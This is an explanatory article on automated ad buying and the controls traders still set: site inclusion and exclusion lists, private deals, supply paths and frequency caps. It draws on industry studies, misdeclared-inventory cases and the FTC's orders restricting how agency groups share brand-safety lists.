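# What people still control in automated ad buying: site lists, private deals, supply paths and frequency caps

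## How machines buy ads and where people still set the limits

Programmatic buying is the purchase of advertising space by software, usually in an auction that runs while a web page or app loads. In the mid-1990s, advertisers bought online space in bulk directly from publishers and knew little about who would see their ads. Real-time bidding, the auctioning of single showings of an ad, dates from 2009, when Google opened the first large exchange for it, according to Chen (2025) in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*. The unit of sale became the impression, one showing of one ad to one person, although buyers still quote prices per thousand impressions (CPM).

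Advertisers now buy hundreds of billions of impressions at auction every day, according to the Media Rating Council's *Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026). Most of the money goes to auctions that one company runs from end to end, such as those inside search engines and social networks. The rest is spent in an open market of separate companies whose systems exchange messages in a common format, OpenRTB. Buyers have control in the open market because they can choose among many sites, sellers and terms.

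A demand-side platform (DSP) is software that bids for ad slots in this market on behalf of advertisers. A supply-side platform (SSP), also known as an exchange, offers publishers' slots to DSPs and runs the auction. Traders, who usually work for advertising agencies, operate the DSP. They set rules beforehand for which sites and apps may carry the ads, which private deals to use, which companies to buy through, and how often one person may see the ad. They do not approve individual purchases, and the rest of the process between a page opening and an ad appearing runs unsupervised.

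### From page load to bid request

When someone opens a news article with an empty ad slot beside the text, the publisher's ad server, the program that fills the slots on its pages, first looks for an ad that the publisher's own sales staff have sold. If it finds none, a request for bids goes out, typically to several SSPs at once. *IAB Tech Lab finally defines what a programmatic auction actually is* (PPC Land, 2026) goes through the twelve-step account of this process that IAB Tech Lab, the standards body that maintains OpenRTB, published in June 2026. An SSP may offer the slot straight to DSPs or pass the request to a second SSP that does so, which means one slot can reach one DSP by several routes, called supply paths. IAB Tech Lab regards more than two or three hops as rare and generally suboptimal.

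The SSP checks that the seller has the publisher's authority to sell, and may attach audience data of its own. It then sends out a bid request, which describes the slot: the site or app, the dimensions, the floor (the lowest price the seller will take), the deadline for answers, and whatever data the seller has on the device, the place and the person. Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for DSPs* also includes a flag that restricts bidding to private deals, and a record of every party that sells or resells the impression. A trader's rule can act only on what the request contains. *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2013 logs of iPinYou, then China's largest DSP. The logs have a separate column for the anonymous code that the exchange supplied when it masked a page's address, and no rule about page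 addresses can match such a code.

Many requests never reach a given DSP, and traders cannot recover them through its settings. The DSP's operator tells each exchange what to send; Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* describes filters by region, language and time of day, along with a ceiling on requests per second. The exchange may then make its own selection. *Less Traffic, Better Outcomes* (Shianifar, Mramor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Huawei's exchange, which handles over 20 billion requests a day. The exchange had forwarded all eligible requests, though fewer than 40% of them drew a bid. For each request and DSP, the new system estimates the chance of a bid and its probable size, compares this with what rival buyers would probably offer, and forwards the request more often where the DSP has better prospects. The researchers ran it on one of four slices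 of the traffic and kept the other three as a control. Over a recent fourteen-day window, requests to DSPs fell by 34.2% and the exchange's net revenue rose by 4.6%.

### Where the four limits act

The DSP checks each request it receives against the settings of its campaigns. Google's *Troubleshoot your deals and line items* describes a tool that counts the potential impressions lost at each step of this stage in Display & Video 360, Google's DSP. The tool first lists the checks that Google itself imposes, against fake traffic, sellers without the publisher's authority and domains that Google has blocked. It then lists the rules of the line item, the part of a campaign that has its own budget and targeting. The servers may apply these checks in a different order.

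Site lists, deal choices and supply path choices all apply at this stage. An inclusion list contains the only sites and apps where the campaign may buy, and an exclusion list contains those where it may not. A request that either list rules out goes no further, however valuable the slot. A private marketplace deal offers slots to chosen buyers on agreed terms, and the bid request carries a deal ID that the line item either targets or does not. Traders can restrict supply paths, for instance by leaving out an exchange or refusing slots from publishers that have no public file of authorised sellers.

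A frequency cap applies after a request has passed the targeting rules and the DSP has found an ad that fits the slot. The DSP then looks up how often this person, device or household has already seen the campaign, and drops the request if the count has reached the cap. The lookup needs an identifier such as a cookie, and Google's tool separately reports the requests that fail because they lack one.

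People set site lists, private deals, supply paths and frequency caps before the page loads. These rules allow or block each ad request, but they don't rank the permitted slots. A rule left blank allows every request. Google's *Set targeting* warns that a line item without any targeting will try to buy every impression available through the platform.

### Value, bid and budget

For each campaign that is still eligible, the DSP calculates what the impression is worth, usually by multiplying the probability of a result by the amount the advertiser will pay for it. Zhang and colleagues put the usual click rate for desktop display ads at around 0.1%, so if an advertiser will pay up to $2 for a click, an ordinary impression is worth $2 × 0.001, a fifth of a cent, or a CPM of $2. One advertiser in their logs, promoting a mobile shopping app, had a click rate of 0.444%, and at that rate the impression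 is worth a CPM of $8.88. The advertiser's instruction is the same in both cases, but a model predicts the click rate for each request, and the higher prediction alone makes the impression worth more than four times as much. If several campaigns in one DSP qualify for the slot, they compete in an internal auction before the DSP sends out any bid.

The bid itself is usually lower than the value. Exchanges used to charge the winner the second-highest bid, which made it safe to offer the full worth of the impression. Under the first-price rule that has replaced this, winners pay what they bid, and an advertiser who bids full value gains nothing by winning. DSPs therefore discount their bids, a practice known as bid shading. If *v* is the value, *b* the bid and *W(b)* the probability that *b* wins, the DSP looks for the *b* that makes (*v* − *b*) × *W(b)* as large as possible. Say *v* is a CPM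 of $2, and these are the options:

| Bid (CPM) | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | 60% | $0.24 |
| $1.20 | 40% | $0.32 |
| $0.80 | 15% | $0.18 |

The DSP bids $1.20. In practice it has to estimate its chances of winning, because exchanges do not tell losing bidders the winning price. *Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that picks the discount for billions of requests a day at Meituan, a Chinese internet company. The discount must fall between a lower and an upper limit that people set by hand. Presumably the platform's engineers choose these limits, and a trader may never learn what they are.

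Budget pacing then determines how many of the permitted slots the campaign bids on. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (Lee, Jalali and Dasdan, 2013) describes a method from the DSP Turn that divides the day into periods and gives each campaign a pacing rate, the share of eligible requests it bids on. Suppose a campaign bid on 50% of eligible requests in the last period and spent $125, and the plan for the next period is $100. The new rate is 50% × 100/125, or 40%, with a correction for any expected change in traffic or in the share of bids that win. The advertiser sets the daily budget and a ceiling on the average price. The software calculates the spending schedule and the pacing rate. For campaigns with a fixed bid, it also calculates the predicted response below which it doesn't bid.

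Pacing has a large effect on how much the human limits matter. A campaign with enough money to buy every slot its rules permit would get exactly what the rules describe. If a campaign can afford only one permitted slot in a thousand, it gets something close to the thousandth that the model scores highest, and its rules determine little beyond excluding the rest of the web.

### The auction

Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for bids, depending on the format and the type of auction, and excludes any that arrive later. The SSP rejects bids below the floor, bids from advertisers the publisher blocks, and bids that break the terms of a deal, so deals are enforced on the seller's side as well as the buyer's. It ranks the rest mostly by price, though a seller may also favour some buyers for commercial reasons or mark down one whose ads often fail to load. The winning bid then goes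 to the publisher's ad server, which can still fill the slot with something else. If the ad does appear, the systems record the price and fees and notify the DSP. The Media Rating Council says the whole process typically takes less than a tenth of a second.

### Who does the work, and how much of it there is

The advertiser sets the goal and the budget. In Chen's example, a campaign has $1,000 to spend between two dates on clicks from machine learning engineers, at no more than $2 a click. An agency usually turns these instructions into settings. Its traders may work in a trading desk, which Google's *Authorized Buyers overview* defines as a division that buys on exchanges for all the agencies of a holding company. The traders set the site lists, private deals, supply paths and frequency caps, but they can choose newer automated modes that take over some of these settings. The DSP's operator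 provides the prediction models, the compulsory checks and the default values.

People cannot supervise automated ad buying more closely because it involves too many small purchases. In the first quarter of 2026, 66 advertisers active in the *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), compiled by the ANA, the US advertisers' association, bought 20.9 billion impressions for $160 million, or less than a cent each.

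- 20.9 billion ÷ 66 advertisers ≈ 317 million impressions each
- 317 million ÷ 90 days ≈ 3.5 million a day each

Each advertiser's 3.5 million daily purchases come to about 41 a second, at an average price of less than a cent. Reviewing one day's purchases at one second each would take a person 40 days without sleep. These figures leave out the slots that the DSP considered but did not get. In the iPinYou logs, it took 64.7 million bids to win 15.4 million impressions. A few people maintain the settings for each advertiser's purchases.

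### Binding and nominal controls

A control that a trader sets in a DSP is binding if removing it would change what the DSP buys, and nominal if removing it would change little or nothing. Whether a control binds depends as much on the rest of the campaign as on the control itself. A cap of ten showings per person per day is nominal if the budget covers only two showings per person per week. The same cap may have a large effect if the budget is several times bigger and the campaign is limited to a handful of sites. A high count of blocked requests doesn't prove that a control binds, because without it the campaign might have ignored those slots anyway, or bid and lost.

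The first thing to ask about a setting is therefore whether it binds. It also matters who chose its content. The trader's colleagues may have compiled a site list by hand, a vendor may maintain it, or the DSP may have supplied it as a default, and the campaign will run the same way in each case. According to Google's guidance on targeting, a change to the default affects only new line items, so older ones keep the old values until somebody edits them.

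Finally, the person responsible cannot always see the result. There were no standards for what an auctioneer had to disclose about its rules and outcomes until the Media Rating Council issued them in January 2026, and companies can still choose whether to submit to its audits. Not knowing the rules can cost advertisers money. *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (Yuan, Wang and Zhao, 2013) examined a British exchange that ran nominally second-price auctions and found that 55.4% of the money went on impressions for which the winner had paid the full bid. The cause was a "soft" floor price, below which the second-price rule did not apply, and advertisers did not always know that it existed. More recently, only 66 of the 86 advertisers that had asked their suppliers for log-level data, the record of each impression, for the ANA's benchmark had received it with permission to use it there.

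People who agree on all of this can still disagree about who is in charge. On one view, a few well-chosen limits shape every purchase the system makes. The site list is applied before the system values a slot, so the system cannot buy space on an unlisted site, however favourable its prediction, and whoever chooses the list determines the character of the result. The ANA's figures lend this some support. The half of its advertisers that got more for their money bought from 32,998 sites and apps, while the other half bought from 67,049. The first group had 54.0% of its spending reach impressions that met the ANA's quality tests, compared with 32.1% for the second. The ANA attributes the gap to deliberate choices.

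The opposite view is that the limits are so wide, so often borrowed and so rarely checked that the software decides where ads run. Nobody has looked through 32,998 sites and apps. The ANA also sorted its advertisers into halves by the same share of spending that it then compared, so some gap was certain to appear, and its figures cannot separate the effect of a shorter list from that of better measurement or more careful staff. Private deals took almost the same share of spending in both halves, 61.1% and 62.2%, which suggests that using deals does little by itself. The same field in the software can hold a list of forty newspapers or 33,000 domains, and with the longer list the model does most of the choosing.

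## Choosing the sites: inclusion and exclusion lists

Many advertisers do not know how many sites their campaigns buy from. In the ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), 46% of responding members said their company tracked the number of sites in a typical campaign, 39% said it did not and 15% did not know.

### Buying without a list

In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024) studied ads from ordinary companies on sites that publish false news. They identified these sites mainly from the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites, and the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit. Their advertising data came from Moat Pro, whose crawlers visited about 10,000 sites a day and recorded which companies' ads appeared. The combined data cover 5,485 sites, of which 1,276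 published misinformation, and 42,595 advertisers between 2019 and 2021.

The researchers also had weekly records of which of each year's 100 most active advertisers used advertising platforms, the services that distribute ads across the web automatically. In an average week, 79.8% of the advertisers that used a platform appeared on misinformation sites, compared with 7.74% of those that did not. A company counts as present whether the crawlers found one of its ads on such a site or a thousand, so the comparison does not measure how much it spent there. Anyone who buys ads across tens of thousands of sites will probably land on a misinformation site at some point. The crawlers recorded only where ads ran, so the data cannot separate companies that had a site list from companies that had none.

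Ahmad and colleagues surveyed 442 executives and managers, recruited through the executive education programmes of two universities, and only 20% believed that their own company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Respondents could ask the researchers to check. Of the companies that were checked and were in the advertising data, about 81% had ads on such sites. The 20% and the 81% describe somewhat different groups, so the true gap between what managers believed and where the ads ran may be smaller. Still, 62% of the respondents who learned that their company's ads had appeared on misinformation sites said they were surprised.

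Advertising on misinformation sites may also lose a company customers. The researchers let 4,039 American internet users choose a $25 gift card, which one in five would receive, and then told some of them that the company they had picked had run ads on such sites. In the control group, 4% changed their choice. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people told about the ads, and 10 points higher among those also told that companies using ad platforms were far more likely to appear on misinformation sites, so blaming the software would help an advertiser only a little.

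The ANA's study used log-level data from 21 advertisers, covering $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. Each advertiser bought from 44,000 sites and apps on average, with a range from 3,627 to 222,534. (The ANA calls this the average per campaign, but it averaged over advertisers.) The busiest 3,000 sites carried 86% of all impressions, and the rest were spread over a long tail. In part of the data, the ANA compared this tail with the top 500 sites. Ads in the tail were 12% less viewable, meaning less likely to appear on a screen, and the rate of fraudulent traffic was twice as high.

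About 15% of spending and 21% of impressions went to made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, which exist mainly to carry many cheap ads. Their owners buy most of the visitors through clickbait ads elsewhere, then show each one as many ads as possible to recover the cost.

Twenty-one advertisers is a small sample, and another 46 wanted to take part but could not get the data. Some advertising technology companies objected that the participants were unsophisticated buyers, according to AdExchanger's *The ANA Releases Its Second Transparency Report*. The ANA replied by naming 17 of the participants, including Kimberly-Clark, Mondelēz and State Farm. ISBA, the British advertisers' association, found an average of 40,524 sites in 2020, so the American figure was not an outlier.

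Most advertisers already had lists. In the ANA's survey, 59% used both inclusion and exclusion lists, 26% used only exclusion lists and 6% used only inclusion lists. Nearly two thirds therefore had an inclusion list, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 44,000 sites. The survey covered a wider group than the 21 advertisers, but the most likely explanations are that many of the lists were very long, or that traders applied them to only some campaigns. The ANA suggests a third possibility, that exchanges resell slots through further auctions in which the buyer's list gets lost.

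### Building a list

The trader starts with a standard DSP report of impressions and spending for each domain and app, then ranks the domains and apps by value for money. The ANA suggests dividing total spending by the number of impressions that passed its quality tests. Suppose a campaign paid a CPM of $2 on a gossip site, where 40% of impressions passed, and $3 on a newspaper's site, where 75% did. A thousand passing impressions then cost $2 ÷ 0.40 = $5 on the gossip site and $3 ÷ 0.75 = $4 on the newspaper's site, so the newspaper ranks higher despite its higher CPM.

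MFA sites can pass this test easily. They tend to have high viewability and little fraudulent traffic, and in the ANA's data their CPMs were 25% below those of other sites. But Jounce Media, a research firm, found that ads on them were at least 50% less likely than average to get credit for a sale. Visiting a site may not reveal that it is MFA, because many MFA sites show few ads to a person who types in the address and far more to a person who arrives through a paid link. The trader needs to compare the report with a specialist's list of MFA sites or visit the site through a paid link.

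The ANA then advises choosing sellers before sites. A seller is a company such as Hearst or Dotdash Meredith, which may own dozens of sites. A trusted seller deals directly with buyers and preferably sells no MFA slots. In 2023 the ANA recommended picking 75 to 100 trusted sellers, and Reed Smith, a law firm that contributed to the study, estimated that this would yield up to 3,000 sites. Six months earlier the ANA had recommended a few hundred sites, so the number is a rule of thumb. The ANA suggested starting with Comscore's ranking of the largest publishers, Jounce Media's list of 100 leading publishers, or the campaign's own best performers.

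Picking sellers takes less work than judging thousands of domains, and it avoids the risk of being misled by a domain name. The ANA cites "Herald Weekly", an AI-generated made-for-advertising (MFA) site whose name sounds as respectable as the Herald Tribune's.

Buyers load the list mostly by copying and pasting. In Display & Video 360, a line item can take up to 10,000 individual apps and web addresses, according to Google's *App, channel, and website targeting*. Longer lists go into a channel, a saved list that can hold up to 65,000 entries, according to Google's *About channels*. A change to a running line item may take a few hours to affect its bidding.

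Someone must also decide which campaigns a list covers. If an administrator blocks a channel for an advertiser, or for a whole partner account (typically an agency's), the block automatically applies to every campaign underneath. Traders instead attach an inclusion list to each line item, or add it to the default settings for new line items. A line item set up in a hurry may therefore have all the agency's exclusions but no inclusion list.

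The rules differ between platforms. In Adobe's DSP, an advertiser's exclusion list overrides the account-wide list, according to *About account-level and advertiser-level blocked sites lists*, so a site that an agency meant to block for all its clients might become available again to one of them. A site on both an exclusion list and an inclusion list stays blocked.

The last step is to keep the list up to date. The ANA recommends monthly updates, the most common practice in its survey, at 45%. Another 25% of respondents did not know how often their lists were updated. If several line items share a channel, one edit to it updates them all, and Google's *Channels* describes a single command that replaces a channel's whole contents. The ANA also sees a case for sending 95% of activity through the inclusion list and 5% through the open auction to find new sites. The trader then adds those that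 meet the advertiser's standards to the list.

### How the DSP matches a list to a slot

The DSP compares the list's entries with the domain or app identifier declared in the bid request. A domain entry usually covers its subdomains too. Under the rules in Index Exchange's *How domain targeting works*, an entry for website.com also covers blog.website.com and support.blog.website.com, but an entry for blog.website.com does not cover news.website.com.

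Platforms differ on whether a list can include anything more precise than a domain. Google accepts addresses up to two folders deep, so a trader can list one section of a newspaper. Index Exchange accepts no folders. According to Zeta Global's *Site Targeting*, the manual of another DSP, a trader who wants to avoid only eBay's gardening pages has to exclude all of eBay. The same list can therefore lead to different purchases on different platforms. Google also does not let traders use these lists to exclude its own domains, such as youtube.com.

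OpenRTB identifies a phone app by its app store entry rather than by a domain. The field definitions on pkg.go.dev, a software documentation site, specify a package name such as com.foo.mygame for Google Play and a number for Apple's store. An app in both stores therefore needs two entries on an inclusion or exclusion list.

Web entries can also let in apps that the trader didn't list. When a trader targets a newspaper's website in Google's DSP, the DSP also targets the newspaper's app by default. Another company's app may also declare a web address to indicate its subject matter. If a news app gives the newspaper's address for an article it displays, the ad slot can match the newspaper's entry. A trader who wants only web pages has to choose them in a separate setting for environment type.

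List entries are hardest to match to television apps. Some broadcasters use one general identifier for several apps, and Google warns that excluding it does not exclude the individual apps. Pixalate (2026), a company that sells fraud detection, looked for app identifiers in bid requests that it could not match to any known app. It classed 17% of identifiers on Roku, 51% on Amazon Fire TV and 74% on LG televisions as malformed, unidentified or fraudulent. These are shares of identifiers, not of ads, and a few well-known apps may account for most viewing. An inclusion list shuts out every identifier that belongs to no known app, which an exclusion list cannot usefully do.

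This matching relies on sellers honestly declaring which site an ad will appear on. In 2022 the researcher Braedon Vickers found that ad space on local newspaper sites owned by Gannett, such as the Detroit Free Press, had been auctioned as space on USA Today, which Gannett also owns. An advertiser seeking national sports coverage could have ended up next to a regional story about mistreated dogs, as Marketing Dive noted. Ads.txt, the public file of authorised sellers that the industry uses to detect false domains, did not help because Gannett owned all the sites and sold through the same accounts. The mislabelling lasted from May 2021 until 4 March 2022. Gannett called it an unintentional error, according to MediaPost's *Gannett Spoofed Advertisers For 9 Months, Researchers Say*.

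A similar case at Forbes affected advertisers with either kind of list. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* (2024) described a subdomain, www3.forbes.com, that had carried ads since at least 2017. The subdomain showed Forbes articles as slideshows, and one reader who clicked through 52 slides was shown more than 200 ads, compared with 3 to 10 in an ordinary Forbes article. Most visitors came through paid ads on other sites, and Forbes kept the pages out of search engines. Under the usual matching rule, an inclusion list containing forbes.com would have admitted the subdomain.

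Buyers who excluded the www3.forbes.com subdomain still had ads there. Some of its slots passed through Media.net's auction software and reached four SSPs with www.forbes.com as the declared address. AdExchanger's *Why Does Ad Tech Still Fail To Spot* reports that The Trade Desk, a large DSP, had blocked www3 for years but still bought ads there.

The scale is in dispute. Forbes and Media.net blamed a coding error that they said affected about 1% of the subdomain's impressions, but one agency buyer found the mismatch in about 20% of what the agency had bought from Forbes that year. Forrester's *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites* reports that five advertisers traced 10% to 28% of their Forbes.com impressions since 2022 to the subdomain. That range probably includes slots whose address was declared correctly, which would mean the ordinary matching rule caused more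 of the damage than the false declarations did.

An advertiser can also block an ad later, when its ad server is about to deliver it. Google's *Ad blocking FAQs* describes how this works in Campaign Manager 360, its ad server for advertisers. If the page is on a list of flagged domains, the server sends a transparent image instead of the ad. In principle, this could catch some pages that the DSP missed because they used a false name. But it does not work in mobile apps, and for most formats the advertiser still pays the serving fee, which a block in the DSP avoids.

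### What each kind of list leaves open

Suppose that 1,000 sites exist on the day a trader reviews them, and that 900 suit the campaign and 100 do not. The trader can put the 900 on an inclusion list or the 100 on an exclusion list, and that day the two lists permit exactly the same purchases. After that, 50 new sites appear every week, and the trader would reject 10 of them. If nobody updates the lists, this is what happens:

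| Weeks since the review | Sites open under the exclusion list | Unwanted sites among them | Sites open under the inclusion list | Suitable new sites it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 40 | 900 | 160 |
| 12 | 1,500 | 120 | 900 | 480 |
| 52 | 3,500 | 520 | 900 | 2,080 |

A neglected exclusion list lets in bad sites. After a year, about 15% of the sites it allows are unwanted, and their share of spending may be higher if they are MFA sites, because bidding models tend to bid on cheap slots with high viewability. To keep the list clean, the trader has to inspect all 50 new sites every week. With an inclusion list, the trader can inspect ten of them, or none, and the only harm is that the campaign misses some good sites. Neither list helps if a site gets worse after the review.

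The ANA concluded that exclusion lists were largely ineffective and that keeping up with new domains was futile. David Kohl, the head of TRUSTX, called the lists "a fool's errand" in Digiday, but his company runs a marketplace for ad slots on selected publishers' sites and gains when buyers narrow their choice of sites.

In the ANA's study, however, 500 of the 4,500 known MFA sites on the analysts' list accounted for 98% of the MFA spending. An exclusion list of those 500 sites would have stopped nearly all of it, at least until the owners opened new sites.

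Later figures also suggest that exclusion can work. A later ANA benchmark found that the average number of sites and apps had fallen from 44,000 to 22,634, and that MFA sites' share of spending had dropped from 15% to 6.2%. That share stayed between 0.4% and 0.6% during 2025, then rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, when the ANA warned about the growth of sites full of AI-generated material. The number of sites has not kept falling, and in early 2026 it was above 22,634 for both halves of the ANA's advertisers.

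Exclusion lists that a specialist maintains for many buyers at once probably account for much of this improvement. Sharing a list makes the weekly inspection affordable. Lists of 3,000 sites can't explain the improvement, because few advertisers in the benchmark seem to use them. After the ANA published its first results in June 2023, many companies in the supply chain began to offer shared exclusion lists as MFA blocking services, and GroupM, a large group of media agencies, announced protections of its own. But the participants in the benchmark have changed over the years, and advertisers that volunteer for it are likely to be more careful than most.

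### What blocking costs

Many advertisers also exclude pages whose address contains a keyword such as "shoot" or "fire". AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* reports a 2025 test of this practice by the verification company Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Reuters. They took pages that IAS's software, which tries to judge the meaning of a text, had cleared as suitable for advertisers, and counted how many would have triggered a typical keyword blocklist. The share was 54% on the news site in June and 4.27% in the lifestyle section in September. The flagged lifestyle pages included an article about the filming of "The Devil Wears Prada 2", because its address contained the word "shot".

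The test counted pages rather than ads and involved no real campaigns, so it doesn't show that Reuters would lose 54% of its advertising. The share of pages blocked can overstate or understate the share of advertising lost. In the lifestyle section, the 4.27% of pages that were blocked carried 13.5% of impressions, more than three times the section's average per page. The article doesn't give the share of impressions on blocked news pages.

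IAS sells the software that it compared with keyword lists, and Reuters loses money when advertisers avoid news, so both had a reason to publish a large number. IAS says that keyword blocking alone stops only 0.25% of the impressions that pass through its platform. That figure covers every kind of site and includes clients who block few words or none, so it is weak evidence about news publishers. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters Digital, says that most advertisers use extensive keyword lists. He adds that the lists go out of date, and that some advertisers who blocked "Paris" after the Notre-Dame fire in 2019 never removed it and so missed the coverage of the 2024 Paris Olympics.

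Publishers can lose revenue to a block they cannot see. XDA Developers, a site with articles and forums about mobile devices, lost 30% of its revenue overnight when Google's DSP stopped buying there, according to AdExchanger's *How The Tech Site XDA Developers Solved The Mystery*. The same thing had happened in 2017, and the site had taken weeks to notice. After the third time, in October 2019, XDA moved its advertising to another management firm, PubGalaxy.

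PubGalaxy discovered that Google had been sending notices about rule violations for years, mostly over forum posts, and that the previous firm had never passed them on. XDA removed ads from many old pages and repaired dead links. PubGalaxy checked for bot traffic and accidental clicks and found nothing unusual. It then tried to buy ads on XDA through its own account in Google's DSP and found that 90% of the site was unavailable. Almost six months into the search, XDA removed the ads that one of its outside service providers had been placing on its pages. The DSP started bidding again the next day, though nobody outside Google knows whether the removal was the reason.

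Platforms keep their reasons secret so that dishonest publishers cannot learn how to get round the rules, but that secrecy also left an apparently honest publisher guessing for half a year. The block also overruled advertisers, since presumably even a trader with XDA on an inclusion list could not have bought there.

Exclusions in an advertiser's own account can be almost as hard to notice, since campaigns inherit them from settings the trader may never open. *Campaign blocking reasons*, a user guide from the DSP Eskimi, recommends regularly auditing exclusion lists, including inherited ones, to remove entries that nobody can justify any more.

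### Broad lists and narrow lists

The best evidence for narrow lists comes from the ANA's accounts of two large advertisers. In 2017, JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites carrying its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000. Its results did not get worse, and the price of impressions hardly changed. General Motors found in 2018 that its ads had run on more than 800,000 web properties despite its exclusion lists. It tested inclusion lists of 15,000 and 4,000 sites at the same time and saw no harm to the performance measures it had set beforehand.

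These are the companies' own accounts, and General Motors' figures also show how little some cuts achieve. An inclusion list of the 28,000 properties that carried 99% of its impressions would have removed over 96% of the sites but changed only about 1% of the purchases. In the ANA's data, a list of the busiest 3,000 sites would have excluded 14% of impressions, while made-for-advertising (MFA) sites had 21%. If the part of the data in which the ANA measured MFA was typical, some MFA sites must have been among the busiest 3,000. A trader who cuts only the small sites would therefore still buy many MFA impressions.

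In theory, if a DSP predicted the value of every slot perfectly, no list could improve its choices, because a buyer who always picks the best slots gains nothing from having fewer to pick from. A narrow list helps only if the predictions are wrong or leave out something the advertiser cares about. Both are often true. MFA sites look like excellent value when a campaign aims for viewable impressions at a low price, and a model that predicts clicks doesn't measure whether the article beside the ad is false.

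Narrow lists also concentrate money on large publishers. The ANA makes an exception for small and minority-owned publishers, many of which are in the long tail, and says any reduction should treat them fairly. An advertiser can add them to the inclusion list by name once someone has identified them.

How narrow a list can be depends on the campaign. The average advertiser in the ANA's study bought 1.7 billion impressions in five months, or about 570,000 for each site on a list of 3,000. Large national publishers can supply that many. A campaign limited to one city, or to people who restore old tractors, may run out of ad slots on the same list well before it spends its budget, and the trader will notice the underspending within days. In that case, Eskimi advises checking whether the list is broad enough and adding to it. A list that is too broad is harder to notice because the budget is still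 spent on schedule, so the trader has to open the site report to see where the money went.

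## Who may write the list: agencies, advertisers and the FTC orders

Shared exclusion lists spread the work of inspecting new sites, but in the United States the largest agency groups are no longer allowed to share some kinds of list among their clients. In 2025 and 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, obtained orders that bar these groups from choosing or avoiding publishers on political and some related grounds unless an individual advertiser tells them to.

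### How one list came to serve many advertisers

An agency group buys for many advertisers through the same DSP account, so blocking a site on that account blocks it for all of them. Most clients want to avoid piracy and pornography, so it made sense to keep one list for everyone. The trade term for keeping ads away from material that could damage an advertiser's reputation is brand safety.

Agencies also bought outside ratings of news sites. NewsGuard, whose ratings Ahmad and colleagues used, licenses exclusion lists of sites it considers untrustworthy. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against the agency groups WPP, Publicis and Dentsu quotes emails between agencies from early 2022. In them, IPG, another agency group, told its rivals that it was using NewsGuard to avoid news sources with a failing score. Publicis wrote that clients could apply the ratings through its global exclusion list.

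By then the agencies also had common definitions of unsuitable content. In April 2018 the six largest groups formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their American trade association, the 4As. That September the bureau published the Brand Safety Floor, which described content that no advertiser should support, and the Brand Suitability Framework, which graded content as low, medium or high risk. The framework let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept, since an airline may want to avoid reports of a plane crash that would not trouble a clothing brand.

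In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), with the six groups among its founding members. GARM issued its own versions of both documents in 2020 and added "Misinformation" to the Floor in June 2022. It closed in August 2024, after a congressional investigation and a lawsuit from Elon Musk's company X.

The Floor and the Framework defined kinds of content but did not list sites. For a definition of misinformation to affect a site list, somebody had to decide which publishers fit it and enter their domains in a DSP.

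### The cases in order

The FTC first acted in June 2025, when it challenged Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of IPG, which would combine the third- and fourth-largest media buyers in the country. FTC officials argued that agencies had a history of coordinating decisions about where not to advertise, and that coordination would be easier among five large groups than among six. Omnicom and IPG settled the case.

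The FTC's June draft order on the Omnicom/IPG merger covered political and ideological viewpoints. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* reports that, after public comment, the FTC widened the order to cover judgements about misinformation, journalistic standards and diversity, and added a monitor. The FTC's *Decision and Order* is dated 26 September 2025 and took effect when the merger closed that November.

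On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu in a federal court in Texas. This time they alleged an unlawful agreement under which the six groups had, from 2018, adopted common brand safety standards instead of competing over them. All three companies settled the same day. A second *Complaint* (2026), filed on 30 June, made nearly identical allegations against Havas, the last of the six, which also settled.

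| Agency group | What the FTC alleged | Where the order stands | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnicom, including IPG | The merger would make coordination easier | Final since 26 September 2025 | A monitor, for five years |
| WPP, Publicis, Dentsu | An agreement on common standards | Approved by the court | A monitor at each, for five years |
| Havas | The same agreement | Approved by the court | A compliance officer, with yearly staff training |

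Each order lasts ten years. All the companies settled without admitting they broke the law, so no judge has tested the FTC's evidence against them at trial.

### What the agencies may and may not do

The orders share a definition of forbidden grounds, or "Covered Bases". These are political or ideological viewpoints, including views on whether reporting is misinformation or biased; adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party; and commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, such as diverse ownership. The definition excludes fraudulent content.

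The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP's media-buying business, contains three main bans:

- WPP may not agree with another agency to restrict business with a publisher because of its news or its political or social commentary.
- It may not make an agreement with any third party that directs advertisers' money on the forbidden grounds.
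- It may not rely on exclusion lists, inclusion lists or ratings based on those grounds to decide where clients' ads run, even if it acts alone. Nor may it encourage others to make such lists for it.

The exception is for lists "developed, acquired, or adopted at the express direction of an Advertiser" or of someone acting for the advertiser. A client can therefore have WPP block every conservative site, every progressive site or every site with a poor NewsGuard score. WPP may not offer that list to another client. The orders for Publicis and Dentsu are materially identical, according to the law firm Proskauer.

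Omnicom's exception covers only lists "developed" at a client's express direction, and so does the one in the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Havas Media Group USA* (2026). NewsGuard writes its ratings for general use, so it is debatable whether a client that asks for NewsGuard's standard list has directed anyone to develop it. Omnicom also may not offer one client's list to another on any grounds, political or not.

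For ordinary cases the position is clearer:

| List | For all of an agency's US clients | For one client that has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
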